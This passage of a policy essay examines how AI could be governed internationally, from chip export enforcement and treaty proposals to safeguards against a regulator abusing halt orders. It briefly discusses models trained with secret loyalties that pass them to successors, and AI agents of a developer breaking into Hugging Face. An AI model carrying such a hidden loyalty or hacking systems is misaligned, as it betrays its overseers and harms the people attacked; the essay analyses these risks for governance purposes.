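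If a chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, Megaspeed's money would have bought about 115,000 chips. Linked together, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 25 days.

The government took much longer than that to act against Megaspeed. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reports that the Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, but the department did not add the company to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, until 23 November 2026. In the 18 months after the request for records, 100,000 chips could have completed about 19 runs of 10²⁶ operations.

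In between, Commerce agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the department then passed the case to the Justice Department, according to a New York Times report cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The blacklisting came weeks after the newspaper reported that American officials suspected a former Megaspeed executive, who had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing calls the accusation groundless. The department had added nobody to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

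Experts disagree about what the listing does. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that it will have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy Nvidia chips. The department left out a clause that extends the ban to goods made abroad with American technology, and most of these chips come from Taiwan. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, another rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, so the listing should still cut the company off from those. Since 19 November, shipments of high-end chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil have also needed a licence, with an exemption for American companies.

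Investigators were already suspicious in 2024, so better tracking of chips would not have prevented this delay, though a registry might have helped them prove where the chips were. They also needed help from other governments because the data centres were abroad. Malaysia's trade ministry said it would tell the country's data centres not to host or serve the blacklisted firms.

The American government's decisions could have sent far more chips to China than Megaspeed bought. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped delivering its H200 chips to China. The department also let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries until it issued a rule against this on 16 November. Inspectors cannot enforce export rules consistently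 if the government keeps changing them.

### An agency or a system of certificates

In *Governance of superintelligence*, published in May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority for AI similar to the IAEA. The authority would cover all projects above a certain level of ability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they used their models.

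The main difficulty is enforcement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the IAEA depends on its members' consent and has no enforcement powers, so an AI agency would have the same weakness. Supporters can reply that detection is still useful because other governments can impose sanctions once they know about a violation. That is a good answer for a training run that takes 290 days, but if the run takes only 29, governments would have to agree on the sanctions beforehand.

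In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that certifies countries rather than companies. A country would be certified if its own regulator enforced minimum standards. Trade sanctions are central to the plan. Certified countries would refuse to import products that depended on AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

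Civil aviation works in a similar way. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses other countries' aviation authorities, and airlines from a country that fails the assessment cannot open new routes to the United States. Enforcement through the threat of losing a market works without surprise inspections of a rival's laboratories.

The certification plan covers only civilian AI, so a government could regulate its companies perfectly and still train a dangerous model in an army laboratory. In the plan's defence, private companies do most frontier development as of 2026, and no major power would sign an agreement that opened its military sites. But the plan would offer much less protection if governments took over the most advanced work, which is more likely if they come to see that work as decisive for their security.

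### A ban or a threat of sabotage

MIRI's draft treaty goes much further. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor many smaller ones. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen chips each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about five years to reach 10²⁴, so groups of chips this small could go uninspected without posing much danger. An undeclared data centre would itself be a violation, as an undeclared reactor would have been under the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, since better algorithms would otherwise make the limit on training obsolete.

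Training DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model, took about three times as much computation as the treaty would permit. Governments would have to give up most further progress in general-purpose AI, and its medical and economic benefits, to avoid a danger that many experts doubt. MIRI concedes that the political will does not exist. Its best reply is that a serious accident could change that quickly, and diplomats would then need a finished text. Even people who would vote against the treaty therefore have a reason to work out its details now. But a finished text would not help if, as some forecasts have it, the first serious accident leaves no chance to respond.

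In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI assume that rivals will not trust each other. They argue that a government that sees a rival close to AI dominance will try to stop it, first with spying and covert cyberattacks on the training run, and might eventually bomb the data centre. If every major power expects this, none has much to gain from racing ahead. They call this deterrence *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

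Nobody can see the moment when AI research becomes a bid for dominance, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. A government might strike too late, after somebody had already copied the model, or start a war over an ordinary product. It would also have little time to decide, since 100,000 chips need only a month. Hendrycks and his co-authors can answer that governments already have the means to sabotage each other's data centres, whether or not anybody recommends it. It would then be safer for them to agree in advance on what would provoke an attack and to share enough information to avoid false alarms. Deterrence therefore needs much of the same verification as a treaty, and it is more dangerous when the verification fails.

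### The G7 and the United Nations

Governments have so far agreed to far less than any of these plans would require. On 17 June 2026, five days after the order against Fable 5, AI executives had lunch with the G7 leaders in Évian-les-Bains, France. The Indian Express' *AI industry leaders at G7 Summit call for US-led coalition* reports that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American-led coalition to set rules for AI. Amodei wanted its members to share access to frontier models and trade chips among themselves while excluding China. Altman proposed an international forum with common testing standards and impartial analysis of risks.

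Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead, but the meeting produced nothing binding, according to Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026). The leaders also discussed giving "trusted partners" access to American models. The order had just reminded them how much they depended on Washington. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that nobody would pay for American AI if someone could shut it off at any moment. Pesce (2026), in *Turing Police*, sees the order as the police half of Gibson's institution and the proposals as the registry half, with the police coming first.

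A coalition of democracies could share examiners and stop developers from moving to whichever member had the weakest rules. It could slow China by denying it chips, but it could not inspect Chinese laboratories without China's permission, which China would have little reason to give if it were shut out.

The United Nations includes both sides. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to publish yearly assessments of AI's risks and opportunities. It appointed the members in February 2026, over the objections of the United States. The panel covers only non-military AI and has no right to tell governments what to do or to enter data centres. It could still give rival governments a shared account of the evidence, much as the UN's climate panel does.

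### Talks between the United States and China

President Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the US version has "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese version has "AI". On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

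Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but they announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). An inspector would struggle to check such a promise, because the same software can advise an officer or act without one.

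An incident channel is easier to build, but governments can use it to share only what they know. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would likely trigger the channel's use. Congress has not yet required such reports from companies, though California has. Slow investigations would also be a problem. OpenAI took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, Beijing might have spent that week wondering whether the American government had ordered the attack.

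McGuire thinks the September summit's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, and the United States does not want to give up its advantage. Baruch and Gromyko faced much the same deadlock.

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and dozens of organisations signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, and on strong ways to enforce those limits. Their examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without human approval. By early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

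## Preventing the overseer from abusing its power

A body that could enforce such limits on every developer could inspect the strongest AI systems, stop them and perhaps take possession of them. Anyone planning to seize control would want these powers. A government, an agency or a favoured company could use them to gain the lasting control that the body exists to prevent.

Some of an overseer's powers are more dangerous than others because their abuse is harder to undo. A court can lift a halt order, but it can't make officials forget what they learned in an inspection or be sure they have deleted every copy of a model. A law could therefore let one official stop a model quickly while requiring several independent people to agree before anyone in government copies or uses it.

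### How a few people could take power with AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three conditions that would make it easier for a small group to seize a country:

- AI systems openly loyal to one leader replace the soldiers and officials who might have refused illegal orders.
- A model has a secret loyalty. It serves its users normally, but its developer has trained it to help a particular person at the decisive moment. If the model also helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
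- A few people have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Nobody has carried out a coup using AI, so the argument is based on how ordinary coups fail. In Moscow in August 1991, the plotters gave up within days after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, an order that AI soldiers loyal to the plotters would have obeyed.

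An AI authority could help create all three conditions. It could halt every strong model except one, giving that model's owner exclusive access. Its examiners might be the only outsiders able to find a secret loyalty in a military model, and a corrupt director could tell them not to look. But without an authority, a company's own executives could plant such a loyalty with even less chance of discovery.

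### Capture by the industry

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control of their regulator. The US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states and approved no new major carrier in 40 years, according to Townhall's opinion column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). The column accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of seeking similar protection. Audits cost a large company a smaller share of its revenue than they cost a start-up. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.1 per cent of it, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million spends 40 per cent.

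The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, also warned about capture and "regulatory moats" in September 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). CDT supports well-designed checks, but its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cautions that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears too narrow to have changed much. A 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers could largely decide for themselves whether the law covered their software.

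Companies can capture their regulator without bribing it. Most experts on frontier safety work for the developers (Fortune, 2026), so a new agency would have to learn and hire from those companies. Outside evaluators may also have ties to them. David Sacks called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and Townhall says some of Anthropic's investors fund groups that campaign for AI safety. Such ties don't show that any of METR's results were wrong, but they are a good reason for someone else to repeat its tests.

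The companies also help write the rules. OpenAI published its proposal for a federal framework the same week in June that Altman met congressional leaders. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills on frontier AI failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. This pattern is consistent with regulatory capture, but cautious legislators might also have copied practices they knew companies could follow. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) maps both industry interference and government complicity.

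Legislators can avoid part of the problem by exempting small companies. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire licensed verifiers, according to amuse in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. The argument that regulation protects incumbents from competition is therefore much weaker against this bill than against a licence that depends only on a model's size. Amuse is more concerned about a shortage of verifiers, which could hold up a new model as effectively as a ban. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on whether the verifiers remain independent of the companies they check, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

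The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer would lose its own money if it overlooked a danger, whereas a lenient verifier might lose nothing and even gain customers. This would work well for a cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage, but an insurer has little reason to fear a claim after a permanent seizure of power, because there may be no court left to enforce it.

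### Who gets the full model

Companies can obey a regulator's rules and still end up with too much power. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, the programmer Jeremy Howard (2023) argued that licensing would lead to this. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, so a rule that demands safe models leaves the public with a restricted service while the developer's staff keep the full model. The staff can study and alter its parameters and use it to build the next one faster than outsiders can, so their lead grows.

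Licensing would also make it harder for newcomers to catch up. The licensing board would decide who may build the technology, which Howard thought would make the board "potentially the most powerful group in the world". He expected people who crave power to seek jobs in the companies and in the government departments that make these decisions.

Events in 2026 partly support his view. When the Commerce Department relaxed its order against Anthropic's models, it first let only organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5. Whoever writes such a list can leave out critics and political opponents. But companies also restrict access without any regulator. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) describes criticism of an Anthropic policy that let the company silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems.

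Howard would regulate risky uses of AI, hold the people responsible liable, and require disclosure when somebody connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. He reasoned that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The Hugging Face breach is a serious problem for this argument because most of the hacking came from an unreleased model that its developer was testing. Rules for customers would not have applied.

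A regulator could address some of Howard's concern by requiring developers, as a condition of their licence, to give competing researchers and defenders supervised access on equal terms. This would make exclusive access less likely, but every additional user is another person a spy might steal the model from.

### Halt orders as a political weapon

A halt order gives a company's competitors time to catch up, so an official could use one to punish a company that criticised the president. An official could also threaten a halt, perhaps without leaving a public record, until the company agreed to something unrelated to safety.

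Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that informal negotiations ended both the June order against Anthropic and the White House's reported pressure on OpenAI within weeks. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary rules. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* also concludes that the White House ultimately decides which models companies may release. None of this proves a political motive, but outsiders would have seen much the same thing if there had been one.

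The July FRONTIER Act has better rules for halting a model than the export-control law that the government used in June. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days unless the Commerce Secretary renewed it with a fresh finding. Each order would have to state its basis and what the developer must do to end it. The Secretary would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing.

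The trigger is the weak point because the *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and "impending" is as vague as "imminent". The bill also limits what a court can do about a provisional order, though amuse reports an exception for constitutional claims.

An abusive order could do lasting damage even if it expired on time. A provisional order followed by a final one could keep a model off the market for 135 days. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, competitors' models could by then complete tasks more than twice as long as when the first order took effect.

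### Exempt military and intelligence systems

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Governments have a good reason for such exemptions, since a public report on a military hacking system would help its targets defend themselves. But a leader who planned to take power by force would probably use these systems. An exemption also gives officials an incentive to label an ordinary project military to avoid examination.

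Secret surveillance in the United States shows what hidden oversight can achieve. Since 1978 a special court has reviewed government requests to spy on suspected foreign agents inside the country. By the end of 2012 it had received nearly 34,000 applications and refused 11. Its judges said they often made the government change an application before approving it, so the number of refusals understates their influence. But the court also let the National Security Agency collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls, which the public learned only in 2013 from documents Edward Snowden leaked. The judges had usually heard only the government's lawyers. In 2015 Congress told the court to appoint outside lawyers in important cases to argue for privacy and civil liberties.

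Secret examiners could test military AI too, as long as some of them work outside the armed forces. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggests pairing an institution that can do classified research, such as RAND, with civil rights experts, such as those at the Center for Democracy and Technology. If they had security clearances, they could test whether a military model has a secret loyalty or would obey an order to arrest the legislature. They could then tell Congress whether the model passed, without revealing what it can do to an enemy's computers.

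### How much surveillance is enough

An oversight regime becomes more useful to a tyrant the more it has to monitor. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined an extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that would probably destroy the civilisation that discovers it, unless people can be stopped from misusing it. If an invention let anyone destroy a city, and one person in a million would do so whatever the punishment, about 8,000 people worldwide would use it that way.

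To stop them, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, software would look for suspicious behaviour, and officers would check what it flagged. He estimates that if the cost fell to $140 a person each year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world income.

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom's argument needs only a few, so the objection succeeds only if there are almost none or if they rarely have the skill. Readers disagree about whether he recommends the Panopticon, but *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay, accepts that he offers it as one consideration, not a final verdict. Bostrom warns that building such a system risks "turnkey totalitarianism", even if nobody intends to use it that way. He adds that building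 one carefully in calm times might prevent governments from building a worse one in a panic.

Policing frontier AI currently requires far less. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so an authority can watch large data centres, chip sales and a few companies. Howard doubts that this would be enough, because people could train a model together on their home computers. A million computers, each contributing 10¹³ useful operations a second, would perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months. Slow home internet connections would probably make training take much longer, and a project with a million volunteers would be hard to keep secret.

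Better algorithms are a more serious problem. If efficiency keeps improving 2.8-fold a year, sixteen H100 chips will be able to train a model in a year, about six years from now, that is as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today. In under nine years, a single chip could do the same in a year. People who download open weights don't need a training run. An authority that wanted to catch every case would eventually have to watch small offices and private homes.

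Each extension of monitoring should remove more risk than it adds. Suppose the chance of a permanent seizure of power over ten years is 5 per cent without monitoring, and that a seizure by the people who run the monitoring would be equally bad. All the figures in the table, including this one, are invented for illustration.

| What the authority watches | Original risk that remains | Added risk of abuse | Total |
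|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Large data centres | 2% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Everyone's computers as well | 1.5% | 1.5% | 3% |

Watching everyone is worse than watching only the data centres, though it looks worthwhile compared with watching nothing. Extending monitoring from data centres to everyone removes half a percentage point of risk but adds 1.3 points, before counting the loss of privacy. The result would change if small machines became able to train dangerous models. If watching data centres left 4 per cent of the risk in place instead of 2, the total would be 4.2 per cent, and universal monitoring would be the better option.

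Nobody knows the real figures, which is a reason to start with the measures that are easiest to limit and undo. Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures of this sort in biotechnology, such as tracking key equipment, checking customers and protecting whistleblowers. He also describes "structured transparency", in which a monitoring system works only if several independent parties consent, and officials see only the information they need. An inspector could then learn that a data centre had exceeded a limit without reading its customers' messages.

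### What the safeguards cost

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes governing AI through separated powers and overlapping authorities, like those in a federal constitution. Applying this to a body that can halt models would require several safeguards, each with a drawback.

| Safeguard | Abuse it makes harder | Cost in speed | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
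| Separate bodies for testing and deciding | Ordering up a convenient test result | Hours or days | Two bodies see the results |
| Court review | Halting a model without evidence | None at first if review comes afterwards, perhaps weeks if it comes first | A judge and cleared lawyers see the evidence |
| Published reasons | Favouritism and private bargains | About a day | High if the reasons explain how an attack works |
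| Several competing evaluators | Relying on one that is corrupt or mistaken | Days, or longer if evaluators are scarce | Each one could leak |
| Expiry dates | Keeping an order after its reason has gone | None at first, then staff time for renewals | None |
| Coverage of the government's own models | Keeping for officials what others may not have | Delays to military projects | High, since examiners learn of secret systems |

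Using several evaluators can make an authority more honest and more accurate. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of giving a corrupt official the false finding she wants. If she needs two of three to agree and they fail independently, her chance falls to 2.8 per cent. If each would detect a real danger 80 per cent of the time, a majority of the three would do so about 90 per cent of the time. But if the same donors fund all three, a concern raised in Townhall, they may fail together, which would remove the advantage.

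Competition among verifiers also has to reward accuracy. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* favours a voluntary market of licensed verifiers, much like the one in California's SB 813. An agency could assign verifiers to companies, as the researchers did in Gujarat, to keep them from competing on leniency. Verifiers also need more access than they have now. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features standard in older industries, and it calls for deep, secure access to companies' confidential information.

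### A halt order on classified evidence

Suppose the head of an AI agency used to work for a developer called Alder, which supplies the army. She orders Alder's rival, Birch, to halt its newest model, saying classified intelligence shows that a foreign group is about to use it to black out several cities. She may be right, or she may be exaggerating to help Alder. Good safeguards would let the order stand if she is right and end it quickly if she is exaggerating.

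Under the export rules the government used in June, Birch might receive an order in a letter that gave no details. It could appeal to the department that sent the letter, but the order would have no automatic end date. The July FRONTIER Act would give Birch a stated basis for the order, a hearing and a 45-day limit. But Birch would first have to argue its case inside the administration, and an order issued in bad faith could last for weeks before a court fully examined the evidence.

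With all six safeguards, the order could still take effect on Monday. By Tuesday the agency head would have to publish the name of the model, the ability that worried her and the threshold it had crossed, without revealing her sources. Independent evaluators whom she could not choose or dismiss would then use Birch's model and Alder's to try the same attack on a simulated power grid. If both succeeded, she would have to restrict both or explain what made Birch's more dangerous. If only Birch's succeeded, that would support her order. If both failed, the case for it would be much weaker, though a few failures could not rule out the danger.

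This comparison needs no secret intelligence. It would reveal favouritism even if the agency head described Birch's model accurately, because a biased official can tell the truth about one company and keep quiet about another.

The evaluators could not check whether a foreign group really planned an attack, so a judge would hear the intelligence analysts in a closed session within a week, with a security-cleared lawyer arguing for Birch. If the judge remained unsure, the order could continue for two more weeks, but only for the disputed ability. Birch would lose some sales if the intelligence was wrong, but lifting the order by mistake might leave cities without power. Because the order would expire soon, it is reasonable to give the agency the benefit of the doubt once, but the agency head would need new evidence to get it again.

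If the analysts lied as well, the judge might be fooled, and Alder would gain a few weeks' advantage. The order would have to bind the government too, except during supervised testing. Otherwise the halt would give the army exclusive use of Birch's model. Binding the government would deprive the army of a useful tool for those weeks, perhaps when it needed the model to defend the power grid.

All these safeguards assume that the agency obeys the judge. If it defied the judge and sent officers to take Birch's model, the outcome would depend on whether those officers, and the engineers they ordered to hand over the parameters, refused. The agency should therefore have people do this work, even if AI systems could do it faster.
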